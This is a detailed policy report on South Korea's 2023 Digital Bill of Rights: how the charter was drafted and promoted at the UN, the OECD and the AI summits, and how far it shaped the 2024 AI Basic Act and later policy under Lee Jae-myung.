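# South Korea's 2023 Digital Bill of Rights

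## How the charter came about

The Digital Bill of Rights is a South Korean government charter of 28 articles. It lists rights that people should keep as digital technology and AI spread through daily life, and responsibilities that the state, companies and citizens should accept. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) issued it on 25 September 2023, under then-President Yoon Suk Yeol. Its formal title is the "Charter on the Values and Principles for a Digital Shared Prosperity Society".

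Similar declarations predate South Korea's charter. *The New Social Contract and the Digital Bill of Rights* (Jo, 2024) lists more than thirty since 1999. Civil-society groups wrote many of the early ones as appeals without legal force. Governments later issued their own, some as official charters (Spain in 2021) and others as statutes (Portugal in the same year).

South Korea's Digital Bill of Rights is a charter, not a statute. The National Assembly did not pass it, and it neither requires nor forbids anything of companies or individuals, as The Washington Times (2023) reported after a briefing for foreign journalists on 6 October. Park Yun-kyu, the vice minister who presented the charter, told them to think of it as "a constitution that lays the foundations", and added that a society needs ethics as well as laws. Lee, in *Gov't hopes 'Digital Bill of Rights' will set global standard*,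 also calls the charter legally nonbinding and quotes Park's hope that lawmakers and companies will follow it much as the courts follow the constitution. The comparison overstates the charter's force, because South Korea's Constitutional Court can strike down a law that conflicts with the constitution, while a breach of the charter gives nobody grounds to sue. Lim, in *Protecting Citizens' Fundamental Rights in the Digital Age*, quotes the legal researcher Hong Seon-gi, who said more modestly at a ministry meeting in November 2022 that a digital bill of rights has no binding force but can point to the direction of later legislation.

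### Digital deepening and the four futures

MSIT later issued an article-by-article guide to the charter, *디지털 권리장전 해설서* ("Commentary on the Digital Bill of Rights"), dated December 2023 and called "the official commentary" in this report. It explains the charter's two central terms.

"Digital deepening" is the last of three stages. Technology first assists people, then makes up for their limits, and finally works alongside them. The ministry's examples are homely. An office first gets databases and search, then cloud services and video meetings, and then ChatGPT, which writes the document. A driver gets satellite navigation, then driver assistance, then a car that needs no driver. On the farm the sequence runs from automated machinery through the "smart farm" to a robot that tends and harvests the crop by itself. MSIT considers the third stage irreversible and compares it with the Industrial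 Revolution. (The English wording varies: the commentary has "digital sophistication", Yoon's 2023 speeches "deepening digitalization".)

MSIT argues from this that rules written for an industrial society no longer fit. A self-service kiosk cuts a shopkeeper's costs but shuts out some customers. Generative AI speeds up translation but raises the question of who owns the works developers trained it on. The ministry proposes a "new digital order", meaning the laws, policy tools and habits that a society in the third stage would need, and presents the charter as the basic direction for that order.

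The charter's stated goal, a "digital shared prosperity society", comes from a study that the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a government research institute, has run with about ten academic societies since 2021. The researchers listed the forces driving digital change and chose two whose outcomes were most uncertain, whose effects reached furthest and which would produce clearly different societies. One is whether a society pursues innovation or prefers stability, and the other is whether many people share the benefits or a few keep them. Combining the two gives four possible futures.

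| | Many share the benefits | A few keep the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Innovation** | Digital shared prosperity society: a dynamic economy, with redistribution | Digital winner-takes-all society: a dynamic economy, with deep polarisation |
| **Stability** | Safety-oriented communal society: safety and narrower gaps, at a slower pace | Vested-interests society: rent-seeking and monopoly, with little dynamism |

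When the researchers asked the public which future was desirable, 62.3% chose digital shared prosperity and 27.4% the safety-oriented society. According to the official commentary, this shows support for growth through innovation and a fair division of the proceeds. But the lead for digital shared prosperity is hardly surprising, because it is the only one of the four societies that the ministry describes without a drawback. A firmer finding is that nearly nine in ten respondents chose one of the two futures in which many people benefit.

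The survey also predates the charter project. Cha's *62.3% of 2069 Citizens Hope for a 'Digital Shared Prosperity Society'* (the "2069" stands for ages 20 to 69) reported the same percentage from a survey of 2,626 people, which KISDI presented in December 2021, five months before Yoon took office. Respondents chose among imagined societies and were not asked about a bill of rights.

### From the New York Initiative to the cabinet table

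Yoon argued for a new digital order in speeches over twelve months, nearly all of them abroad. He gave two at New York University, exactly a year apart, at events with almost the same name.

The New York Initiative came first, on 21 September 2022. In *Keynote Address by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the Digital Vision Forum*, Yoon called for "a new level of digital order" to protect freedom, solidarity and human rights. He wanted equal access to data and a digital ecosystem that no class could monopolise, and he spoke of a "framework of voluntary norms". He did not mention a charter. The government later turned the speech into a "Korea Digital Strategy" and listed a Digital Bill of Rights among its detailed tasks. At the November 2022 meeting that Lim describes, the experts had a Seoul National University study, done for the ministry, which proposed ten core values: dignity, freedom, equality,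 justice, labour, education, safety, sustainability, peace and democracy. The study's list did not include innovation, which later became one of the charter's five principles.

Yoon told an international audience about the planned charter at Davos on 19 January 2023. His speech, *Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the World Economic Forum* (2023), was mostly about supply chains, energy and health. Towards the end he promised a Digital Bill of Rights that would define the enjoyment of digital technology as a universal human right and offer principles for settling new disputes. This was the first of the speeches in which he described what the document would contain.

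Yoon took a darker tone in a speech at Harvard in April. According to Harvard Kennedy School, he spoke of fake news distorting public opinion and of "digital totalitarianism", and said that a digital order must rest on "legitimacy, common use and sustainability". The official commentary quotes him as also saying in the speech that the order should show particular consideration for the weak.

At the Sorbonne on 21 June, Yoon moved from arguing for a digital order to describing the rules it should contain, and proposed an international body to establish them (*Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the Paris Digital Vision Forum*, 2023). He said developers should have clear rights and duties over digital assets and fair compensation for what they put in. He called data and information public goods and said everyone should have fair access to them. He also said that people who learned of a risk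 should share the information promptly, that regulators should be able to act on it, and that violations should be "strictly sanctioned".

By September the charter was nearly ready. Yoon announced that it was forthcoming at the G20 summit in New Delhi on the 10th and at the UN General Assembly on the 20th. In the UN speech, *Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol before the 78th Session* (2023), he discussed it as part of the "digital divide", one of three gaps between rich and poor countries that he wanted the assembly to address, and said only that it would follow "soon".

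The next day Yoon returned to New York University to speak at the Digital Vision Forum, and told his audience that this speech was more meaningful than the one at the UN. The official English text, *Keynote address by President Yoon Suk Yeol* (2023), is the first public outline of the charter. Yoon called the charter "the international community's compass" for the era of digital deepening and went through its five principles in order.

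On freedom, the first principle, he said that AI must not become a tool for discrimination and that people should express themselves online while respecting the rights of others. The second principle covered fair competition, digital assets, access to data and digital literacy. On safety, the third, he asked for prompt disclosure of risks and warned that disinformation could endanger liberal democracy and the market economies built on it. Under the fourth, he promised to support talent, research and infrastructure, and to remove "ineffective regulations that stifle innovation". The last was international solidarity, including help for the "Digital South", his name for countries where few people have or use digital technology.

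Much of this repeated Yoon's speech at the Sorbonne in Paris. The sentence declaring data and information to be public goods is identical, and the passage on digital assets is nearly so. Yoon still wanted a regulatory system that would take "appropriate measures", but he no longer called for strict sanctions, and he added a whole principle on innovation and deregulation, which the Paris speech had lacked. This may be partly because he had presented the Paris list as rules of digital ethics, a narrower subject. Innovation was also not a new theme, since it is one of the two axes of the 2021 study. Still, the document Yoon described in September was friendlier to industry than the rules he had proposed in June.

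At the New York forum, South Korean institutes and the university also signed an AI research partnership, to which South Korea planned to contribute 45 billion won over five years, according to Asia Economy's *Yoon Announces Five Principles of Digital Rights Charter*.

Four days later, Yoon put the charter before the cabinet in Seoul and gave a reason for it that he had not stressed in New York. He said that countries that lead the debate on norms for a new technology have always gone on to lead the technology and its industry (Asia Economy, *Yoon: "Korea to Lead Net-Zero Alliance and Digital Norms"*). According to the official commentary, he also told each ministry to base its AI and digital policies on the charter. This instruction was the closest the charter came to being binding at its launch, and it applied only to the president's own government. Park presented the full text to the press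 the same day.

### Who wrote it and who was asked

In early May 2023 the ministry gave the cabinet a plan to have a charter ready by September, according to Asia Economy's *Will AI Copyright Be Recognized*. The charter would set out a vision, universal values, the rights and responsibilities of citizens, companies and government, and common principles for settling disputes. The disputes listed in the plan included copyright in the data used to train AI, the use of AI in exams, a tax on robots that replace workers, and liability for accidents with self-driving cars. The charter was to provide a general standard, which each ministry would then apply in its own field.

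Three public institutes did the groundwork. KISDI, the Korea Legislation Research Institute and the National Information Society Agency reviewed foreign charters and the four-futures study, and from these they prepared the charter's basic direction. They brought it to a council on the new digital order that MSIT had set up under Yeom Jae-ho, the president of Taejae University. The council's members came from organisations of older people, disabled people and consumers, from the IT industry and from universities. It met four times, in March, May, July and September. (The May plan speaks of a public-private council as something still to be formed, although the official commentary dates the first meeting to March.)

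The ministry also arranged consultations outside the council. The official commentary gives a total of 14 meetings but describes only eleven, including the council's four. Eight of the eleven took place between July and September, so most of the people consulted commented when the institutes' outline already existed or was nearly complete.

According to the ministry, their requests were mostly general. At the council's second meeting, members asked for help for older and vulnerable people in adapting to digital services. Young people at a July meeting, including YouTubers, start-up founders and care leavers, wanted technology to serve everyone and their own generation to lead the transition. Companies, from telecoms and platform firms to robotics start-ups, asked for suitable rules that would let large and small firms grow together. The heads of 13 universities and the heads of nine academic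 societies both urged the government to write a charter that other countries could accept. Several council members had said much the same in July, arguing that universal content would help South Korea become a global leader.

MSIT also ran an online forum, where it published what was said at the main meetings and invited public comments. The ministry's account of the process includes neither the number of contributors nor any link between specific requests and articles of the charter, so it is hard to judge how much the consultation changed. The charter's articles on access, alternatives to digital services and digital literacy correspond to the plea for older and vulnerable people, but Yoon had been speaking about the digital divide since the first New York speech.

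No group seems to have complained publicly that the ministry left it out. However, the list of participants includes no trade union, although one article covers work and rest for remote and platform workers, and no privacy or digital-rights organisation, although two articles cover personal data and privacy. The ministry's list of council members is open-ended, so such groups may have taken part without being mentioned. In a paper that grew out of a KISDI research project, Jo finds the charter deficient in both procedural legitimacy and substance.

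At its last meeting, in September, the council's members judged that the draft reflected a wide range of voices. They also told the ministry that the discussion had to continue after publication so that the charter would lead to policy.

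## How South Korea promoted the charter abroad

MSIT wrote the Digital Bill of Rights for readers in South Korea and abroad. The preamble declares values that all humanity should embrace and ends by inviting "global citizens" to help build a digital shared prosperity society. The official commentary, *디지털 권리장전 해설서*, presents this as South Korea taking on an international role, saying that a "model digital nation" should lead in innovation and do its best to help form global rules.

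Article 28 says that nations "shall endeavor" to cooperate in making and enforcing universal digital norms and in building joint arrangements for digital risks. The ministry reasons that a state cannot deal with fake images made with generative AI by regulating only at home, because an image made in one country can spread through another almost at once. The commentary suggests that governments join international talks, hold summits and set up international organisations. Article 28 calls for international norms to be enforced, although the charter does not provide for enforcement in South Korea itself.

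South Korea also had a commercial motive. Asia Economy described Yoon's New York announcement as part of a strategy to lead in setting digital norms and so create a favourable environment for South Korean companies and universities. Yoon gave the cabinet much the same reason at the launch. Presumably a company has less to change when foreign rules resemble those it already follows at home. But that advantage depends on other countries adopting similar rules that place requirements on companies, and the charter itself places none.

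The drafters had a foreign audience in mind well before publication. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds Meeting* reports that in July 2023 the council on the new digital order discussed how to link the draft to the principles Yoon had just presented in Paris. Its *Government Announces 'Digital Bill of Rights'* reports that at the September launch, Vice Minister Park called the charter the first to cover the entire digital field, including AI, and said South Korea would lead the global order of norms. The claim to be first is hard to accept given the official commentary's own survey of foreign charters. Spain's earlier charter ranges from privacy and equality to work and digital inheritance, and Portugal's includes principles for designing and using AI.

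### The first presentations, autumn 2023

Park briefed foreign reporters in Seoul on 6 October, while officials were still translating the charter. He told them that South Korea wanted to become a "role model for digitization" and to have a say in the standards being discussed at the OECD and the UN. He offered to share the charter with any interested country, but said South Korea would cooperate with "nations that share our universal values", which is a smaller group than the global citizens mentioned in the charter's preamble.

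The Washington Times noted in its report on the briefing that many governments control what their citizens can see online, including South Korea, whose regulators block North Korean media and pornographic sites. This makes the country a less obvious model for free expression online than for fast and widely available internet access. The briefing produced press coverage, and the January 2024 commentary gave foreign readers a full English text.

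Later in October, MSIT and the foreign and interior ministries hosted an Asia-Pacific consultation in Seoul on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on the principles and aims of digital cooperation. The UN did not plan to adopt the compact until September 2024, so governments could still influence its contents. According to the official commentary, the ministries used the meeting to share the charter's contents and direction.

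On 30 October, the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, chaired a meeting of 24 ministries on how to follow up the charter. Asia Business Daily's *Discussion on Establishing a 'New Digital Order' Gains Momentum* reports the decision that the charter's contents "will be reflected" in the UN compact. Lee added that the world was now paying attention to South Korea's work on digital norms. However, the UN's member states would negotiate the compact, so South Korean ministries could decide only what to ask for.

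On 6 November the ministry shared the charter's contents at an OECD workshop on digital rights, according to the official commentary, which again mentions no agreed text. The ministry also planned to send the UN, the OECD, the United States, Britain and developing countries the results of a yearly review of how South Korean ministries were handling digital problems. The review might have been more useful to a foreign government than the charter, because the first one covered 52 specific disputes, from kiosks to copyright, and what each ministry was doing about them.

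In the same month, 28 countries attended the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the resulting Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed to cooperate on understanding and limiting the harm AI might do, a narrower subject than the charter's. Lee wrote in his foreword to the official commentary that the charter's specific contents had been introduced and discussed in a substantial way at the UN, the OECD and the Bletchley summit. The body of the commentary supports him on the UN and the OECD, but on Bletchley it says only that South Korea attended and took part in discussions of AI and digital norms. South Korean delegates may well have described the charter there, but the evidence is the minister's general statement.

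### Seoul as host, May 2024

In the foreword, Lee wrote that the government would promote its new digital order in 2024 at the follow-up to the Bletchley summit, which South Korea was to co-host with Britain, and at the UN Summit of the Future. An OECD project was a third opportunity to promote it.

Digital Policy Alert's *Korea-OECD Digital Society Initiative* dates the initiative's launch to 20 May, the day before the AI summit opened in Seoul. The ministry planned to introduce the charter to OECD members there, according to a news agency report in The Morung Express, *OECD, South Korea to discuss global governance on artificial intelligence*. Before the charter existed, the ministry's May 2023 plan already included an "OECD Digital Future Forum" to lead discussion of the new digital order, Asia Economy reported.

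The OECD-Korea Digital Society Initiative is the clearest example of the charter's influence in an international organisation. Its subtitle, "Towards a Digital Society for Shared Prosperity", is nearly the same as the charter's stated goal. *Update on The OECD-Korea Digital Society Initiative*, a set of slides by the initiative's chair, Choi, lists its three priorities as inclusion, safety and trust. Its first topics are digital literacy among older people, false information about health, and sexual and other gender-based violence using AI, such as deepfakes. Member countries contribute case studies, and the steering group holds workshops in Seoul.

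The initiative is a real forum with a programme, and South Korean diplomacy deserves some credit for it. It is weaker evidence that the OECD took up the charter, because the wording may have come from South Korea, which supports the initiative. The slides do not name the charter, and the paragraph on the initiative's objective omits "shared prosperity" and refers to the social effects of digital change, including those on human rights. Digital Policy Alert lists all 38 OECD members as taking part and marks the initiative "adopted", but they adopted a forum for exchanging policies.

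The AI Seoul Summit followed on 21 and 22 May. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' Seoul Declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The summit was a promising place for the charter to influence an international text, because South Korea was co-host.

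The declaration and the charter overlap somewhat. In the English text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2024), the leaders call safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". The charter has a chapter on safety and another on innovation, and much of the rest concerns fair access. Bletchley had been a summit on safety, so the broader agenda may reflect what Seoul wanted. But the leaders present the three goals as building on Bletchley. In the paragraphs that follow, which Japan's foreign ministry published in translation, they point to the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process and to the AI safety institutes that several countries were setting up. The declaration's opening does not refer to the charter. The South Korean government had also preferred to discuss innovation alongside safety since at least the 2021 study of four futures, so it could have pushed for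 this even without the charter.

### The UN compact, the international body and the ASEAN project

The UN adopted the Global Digital Compact at the Summit of the Future in September 2024. Eleven months earlier, the ministries had planned for the charter's contents to go into the compact, but there is no evidence that this happened. Lee's statement about discussions at the UN dates from December 2023, well before the final text, so it is evidence only that South Korea had made its case.

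Similar themes would not show that the charter influenced the UN compact either. The UN's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020), which the official commentary summarises in its appendix, already called for an inclusive digital economy, protection of human rights and human autonomy, digital trust and closer global cooperation. The compact, written four years later, could have taken all of these from the roadmap. To show that South Korea's charter contributed, one would need a distinctive phrase shared by both texts or a negotiating record that traced a passage to Seoul.

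The international body that Yoon proposed in Paris does not appear to have been created. Yoon raised the idea again in New York in September 2023, and four days later Park said that MSIT would work with the foreign ministry towards setting up an international organisation. But Article 28 mentions only "global cooperative governance mechanisms", which regular summits could satisfy. The measures Asia Business Daily reported from the October meeting of ministries included the compact, the OECD workshop and talks with major countries, but no new organisation.

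The UN meanwhile pursued its own approach. In September 2024 a panel of up to 39 experts published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which made seven recommendations, as the Austrian regulator RTR notes in *International Organisations and AI*. South Korea took part in the panel's discussions, according to the official commentary. In July 2026 UN member states met for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for discussion rather than the rule-making body Yoon had wanted. ChildFund Korea's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*, a joint appeal by child-rights groups, argued that the world had enough principles, promises and guidelines and that governments now had to act on them.

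The most concrete item in Yoon's New York speech was a promise of US$30 million for a "Digital Innovation Flagship Project" to improve digital access and welfare in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. The project fits Article 27, under which nations should expand digital development aid. But Yoon had already announced it in Jakarta on 6 September 2023, almost three weeks before the charter appeared, and South Korea's digital aid had grown from 270 billion won in 2018 to 450 billion in 2022. Even if South Korea spent the full amount, the project would be evidence of an existing aid policy that the charter later endorsed.

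### Who took the charter up

Most of the attention the charter received abroad was descriptive. Digital Watch's *South Korea's Digital Bill of Right*, an entry in an international catalogue of digital policy, summarises it chapter by chapter. Park, Chae and Mok, three lawyers at the Seoul firm Lee & Ko, explained it to an international readership in *South Korea*. They concluded that the government wanted to take a leading role in international talks on regulation, while at home it preferred self-regulation by the AI industry to strong state control.

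The most prominent endorsement came from Microsoft, whose *New Digital Order* (2024) took its title from Yoon's slogan. In presenting it, Microsoft called South Korea one of the first countries to release such widely applicable principles for technology in the digital space. The endorsement was not independent, because the National Information Society Agency supported the publication and a KISDI researcher helped with it, and both institutes had helped prepare the charter.

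Other mentions of the charter also came from South Korean officials. According to the World Bank, the agency's head, Hwang Jong-sung, said at the bank's first Global Digital Summit that the charter's principles should guide the design of public services. These mentions brought the charter to the attention of foreign officials, but none shows another government using it to write a rule or settle a dispute. No other government or international organisation is known to have adopted the charter or its provisions.

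Any resemblance between the charter and later OECD work can be explained by work the OECD began before South Korea brought it the charter. In 2022 the OECD and Spain ran three workshops on rights in the digital age. That December, the OECD's *Rights in the digital age* (2022) examined free expression, privacy and internet access, and an OECD ministerial declaration covered rights, digital divides, disinformation and online safety. South Korea followed Spain in promoting digital rights through the OECD, which had by then been working on most of the charter's subjects for at least a year. South Korea could add support, money and a phrase to this existing work.

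The charter then became less visible in South Korean diplomacy, although Seoul still hosted many international meetings. In August 2025, during South Korea's year as host of APEC, the forum of Pacific-rim economies, MSIT held a dialogue on digital inclusion. Scoop's *Digital Inclusion For The Elderly Takes Center Stage In Regional Dialogue* describes a case for inclusion based on ageing societies and unequal access. A KISDI researcher spoke at the dialogue about participation and dignity, which are themes of the charter but would suit any meeting on digital inclusion.

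A month later Seoul hosted the Global Privacy Assembly, a meeting of data protection authorities that the official commentary had listed among South Korea's plans under Articles 27 and 28. Twenty authorities signed a statement on data governance for AI, according to CNIL's *Joint Statement on Trustworthy Data Governance for AI* (2025). The statement is a poor measure of the charter's influence because it came from independent regulators working on their own subject.

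At least one presentation from about this time still mentioned the charter by name. Hwang gave a lecture at the UN's economic commission for Latin America, using undated slides with a timeline that runs to 2025. The slides place the charter in a history of digital inclusion policy that starts in the 1980s, after rural broadband, public Wi-Fi and training centres and just before a law on digital inclusion. Hwang presented the charter to Latin American officials as one step in South Korea's experience, rather than as a compass for the world, as Yoon had. There is no sign that South Korean diplomats gave it even this much attention in 2026, after the change of government.

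## The charter and the AI Basic Act

Yoon could order South Korean ministries to use the charter, an advantage it lacked abroad. The best test of his instruction to base AI policy on the charter is the AI Basic Act, the general AI law that the National Assembly passed fifteen months later. MSIT wrote the charter and also administers the Act, so one would expect the charter to have influenced the law.

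### The review, the survey and the follow-up plan

MSIT began with the first of its planned yearly reviews, in which 26 government bodies, from the finance ministry to the police, reported on the 52 issues between 1 November and 29 December 2023. MSIT sorted the issues into 17 fields and matched them to articles of the charter. Some came from the KISDI study of digital change, and others were problems ministries were already working on.

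The ministry called the review a pilot and said it had focused on finding out what the government was already doing. The official commentary, which contains the results, opens with a notice that it does not settle any ministry's policy. The entry on working life shows how little the review required. It cites a 2021 survey in which 87.8% of respondents had received work instructions after hours, and lists countries with a legal right to disconnect. The labour ministry's reported response was talks on platform workers, a telework guideline from January 2022 and help for smaller firms with equipment. None of these measures dealt with after-hours messages, although Article 11 of the charter calls for rest from digital connections.

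MSIT also published a Gallup Korea survey of 2,200 people, conducted online in November and December 2023. Of the respondents, 94.3% thought it important to carry out the charter, but only 18.2% said they knew it, and another 51% had only heard of it. Respondents most often associated the name "Digital Bill of Rights" with "protection", followed by "personal information". Their approval is therefore better evidence of support for protecting people online than of support for the charter's 28 articles.

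More than half of survey respondents (53.5%) named legal and institutional reform as one of the things the charter most needed, ahead of public understanding and cooperation between ministries. Respondents also scored the country's performance on individual articles out of 100. The protection of children and teenagers scored lowest, at 48.3, followed by digital privacy at 51. Respondents favored legislation in general, but they gave their lowest scores to areas that a law on AI would cover only in part.

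On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, science minister Lee Jong-ho presented the follow-up plan to the cabinet. It contained 20 initiatives, eight of them priorities, and Lee said it was "based on the Digital Bill of Rights" (Baek, 2024, *Korea to establish AI copyright system by year-end*). The government would reform copyright for AI-generated content by the end of the year, require watermarks on such content and give telemedicine a legal basis. It would also encourage employers to respect workers' rest and make it easier for people to remove their traces from the internet.

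This plan is the clearest link between the charter and domestic policy, because the responsible minister named the charter as its basis. But some of its measures were already under way. The government had been piloting telemedicine for certain patients since June 2023, and a service that helps young people delete old posts had started that April. On after-hours messages, the government proposed to foster a culture of respect for rest, a weaker measure than the legal right France and Spain had created.

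Baek does not mention the AI Basic Act in the report on the plan, but MSIT probably counted the Act among its priorities, since the ministry wanted such a law and the watermark requirement later became part of the Act.

### How the Act became law

In February 2023, seven months before MSIT published the charter, a subcommittee of the National Assembly merged seven AI bills into one. The official commentary mentions an AI bill still under discussion that December. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended on 29 May 2024, eight days after Lee presented the follow-up plan.

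Members of the new Assembly started again with 19 bills, which they combined into the Act. According to *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Shin & Kim, five of the bills came from Yoon's party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides together. This makes the charter a less likely source, because Yoon could tell his ministers to follow it but had no such authority over the opposition lawmakers who wrote most of the bills.

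The combined bill reached the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December 2024. Members disagreed about its scope and about copyright in the data used for AI, and some objected to a clause on fact-finding investigations. MSIT replied that further legislation could follow, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. Copyright in AI data was also a central part of the copyright reform that the government was due to complete two weeks later.

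The Assembly passed the Act on 26 December, twelve days after impeaching Yoon over his declaration of martial law. The law professor Choi notes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the Act still had overwhelming support from both sides. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it came into force on 22 January 2026.

The Act's purpose is to protect human rights and dignity while strengthening national competitiveness, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Its strictest rules concern "high-impact AI", meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights in any of ten listed fields. These include energy, health care, transport, hiring and lending, police use of biometric data, decisions by public bodies and the assessment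 of pupils. The government can add other fields by decree.

Companies have four main duties:

- They must tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI, and label what generative AI produces (Article 31).
- If they train a system with more computing power than a set threshold, they must identify and reduce its risks throughout its life (Article 32).
- If they offer high-impact AI, they must manage its risks, prepare explanations of its results, protect users and arrange human oversight (Article 34).
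- Larger foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint an agent there (Article 36).

The penalties are small. A company that fails to give the advance notice, appoint an agent or obey a corrective order risks a fine of up to 30 million won, about US$20,000. MSIT also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Still, the Act lets a regulator investigate a company and order it to change what it does.

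### Where the two texts meet

The table lists the six charter articles closest to the Act's subject beside the Act's provisions, using the article headings published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026).

| Charter | Closest provisions of the Act | Missing from the Act, or only partly covered |
|---|---|---|
| **Article 3:** safety and trust | AI Safety Institute (12), measures to build trust (29), safety duties (32) | Digital risks that do not involve AI |
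| **Article 8:** protection from discrimination, respect for diversity | Impact assessment of high-impact AI (35) | A right not to suffer discrimination; cultural diversity |
| **Article 17:** ethical development and use | AI ethics principles (27), companies' own ethics committees (28) | A general duty to act ethically |
| **Article 18:** prevention and disclosure of risks | Safety duties (32), duties for high-impact AI (34) | An article on informing the public about risks in plain terms |
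| **Article 23:** reasonable regulation that respects private initiative | Ethics committees (28), support for certification (30), improvement of rules (20) | A test based on the pace of technology, the maturity of the industry and public acceptance |
| **Article 24:** support for innovation | Research (13), start-ups (18), improvement of rules (20), skilled staff (21), test facilities and data centres (24, 25) | Nothing substantial |

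The charter and the Act match most closely on support for industry. Article 24 of the charter lists five kinds of support: training specialists, investing in research, encouraging start-ups, building infrastructure and improving the rules. The Act has at least one article on each. This is weak evidence of borrowing, because South Korean laws that promote an industry routinely contain a similar list.

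The Act matches the charter least closely on Article 8, because it does not give people a right to protection from discrimination by AI. Under the Act, a company that offers high-impact AI should try to assess the AI's effect on fundamental rights in advance, and public bodies should give preference to products that have been assessed this way. These provisions may prevent some discrimination, but a person whom an AI system has treated unfairly cannot rely on them to obtain a remedy.

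In other respects the Act goes further than the charter. Under Article 3, people significantly affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind its result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. The charter has no equivalent. Its Article 18 calls for open information about digital risks, which would not help a job applicant find out why an AI system rejected her. The charter also lacks the Act's list of high-impact uses, its impact assessments and its agents for foreign companies.

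Much of the charter falls outside the scope of a law about AI. A right to rest from work messages, offline alternatives to digital public services, and the inheritance of digital property would each need other legislation.

### Whether the charter shaped the Act

The government intended the charter to have this kind of effect. Lee Jong-ho wrote in his foreword to the official commentary that the government would use the charter as the standard for new rules, including rules on AI safety. The ministry's entry on safe AI in the same volume links several articles, including 8, 17 and 18, to the AI bill then before parliament. MSIT officials who worked on the Act must have known the charter well, and it may have helped them argue for a law that dealt with safety and industry together.

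Neither the Act's statement of purpose nor its article headings mention the charter. Statutes seldom cite political declarations, so this alone proves little. The notes lawmakers attached to their bills and the committee reports would be better places to look for the charter's influence. When the Act passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) had an obvious opportunity to claim credit, but the summary at the head of its announcement listed new institutions, support for the AI industry and a basis for trust in high-impact and generative AI, without mentioning the charter.

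The dates also weaken the case that the charter shaped the Act. MSIT had issued AI ethics standards in December 2020, whose requirements included human rights, respect for diversity, safety, accountability and transparency. These cover most of the AI principles in Articles 3, 8 and 17 of the charter. In 2022 the ministry added checklists and guides for developers. The merged bill of February 2023 already combined support for industry with special duties for high-risk AI, the basic design of the later Act.

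Even the right to an explanation has a South Korean source older than the charter. In March 2023, six months before the charter, parliament amended the Personal Information Protection Act to let people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision about them or, in some cases, refuse the decision. These rights took effect in March 2024 and bind whoever handles the personal data.

The European Union is a more likely source than the charter for much of the rest. The charter's official commentary gives three foreign examples of biased AI: Amazon's recruitment system, a Dutch system for detecting welfare and tax fraud, and the algorithm that British authorities used to estimate exam grades in 2020. All three fields (hiring, decisions by public bodies and the assessment of pupils) are on the AI Basic Act's list of high-impact uses. However, the European Commission had already proposed special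 rules for AI in recruitment, public benefits and education in April 2021, and the EU reached agreement on its AI Act in December 2023, a year before South Korea's law passed.

*한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (Yang, 2025), an article from a state institute for health and social policy, describes the Act as a mixture of the European model, which stresses fundamental rights, and the American model, which stresses industry, leaning somewhat towards industry. The charter contains a similar mixture, but the Act's can be explained without it.

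The labelling of AI-generated content is the charter's most likely contribution to the Act. MSIT published the charter, Lee presented a plan based on it that included compulsory watermarks, and seven months later parliament passed the Act, which includes a labelling duty. Yet no article of the charter mentions labels. Article 20 says only that society should prevent the spread of false and harmful information. According to the official commentary, US President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 and the G7's code of conduct both dealt with watermarks. The charter may have given the ministry a reason to put labelling on its list of measures, but the idea was already widespread.

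On this evidence, the charter had at most a slight influence on the Act, since lawmakers could have written every provision in the table without it. The charter gave the government a common heading for policies that MSIT, other ministries and foreign governments had mostly begun earlier.

The lawyers' group Minbyun and other civil-society organisations objected that the Act bans no uses of AI, however dangerous, and gives the people affected no effective remedy. Kim and Omaar (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, praised the Act's support for industry but considered its regulations misjudged. They argued that labels, computing thresholds and the high-impact category would create paperwork without making companies more accountable. The two groups want opposite changes, but both doubt that the Act's current duties protect people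 very well.

### Rights policy after Yoon

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the presidential election in June. The new government kept the AI Basic Act but adopted its own slogan. A national AI strategy committee began work on 8 September 2025, aiming to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers and to contribute to a global "AI basic society", roughly one in which the state guarantees everyone access to AI and its benefits.

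The committee drafted *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI plan for 2026 to 2028, in about a hundred meetings over three months. The plan's twelve strategic areas include the AI basic society and regulatory reform, but not the charter. The AI basic society has much in common with Yoon's "digital shared prosperity society", but a government of the other party had little reason to keep his phrase.

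Parliament approved amendments to the Act, which the government promulgated on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act came into force. The amended text includes articles on AI research institutes and one on helping with the cost of AI products and services, which relates to the charter's theme of access. In March 2024, under Yoon, the communications regulator had announced plans for a separate law to protect users of AI services, so that project did not result from the change of government.

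In August 2026 the government published draft AI ethics principles under Article 27 of the Act. Their obvious predecessor is the 2020 AI ethics standards, which covered AI ethics in more detail than the charter did. Industry representatives asked for stronger protection of rights and more guidance for companies.

Two bills from the same summer went further. On 14 August the opposition lawmaker Lee Hae-min, who had also sponsored one of the 19 bills behind the Act, proposed a law with a member of the governing party on the effects of AI on employment. It would give people a right to retraining, help finding new work and a minimum livelihood, according to *AI 전환 충격 선제 대응한다…이해민, 'AI 기본사회법' 발의* (이, 2026). Companies would have to plan retraining and consult staff before large job changes. Companies that displace many workers by using AI would pay a levy into a support fund, and the levy would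 be lower for those that keep or create jobs.

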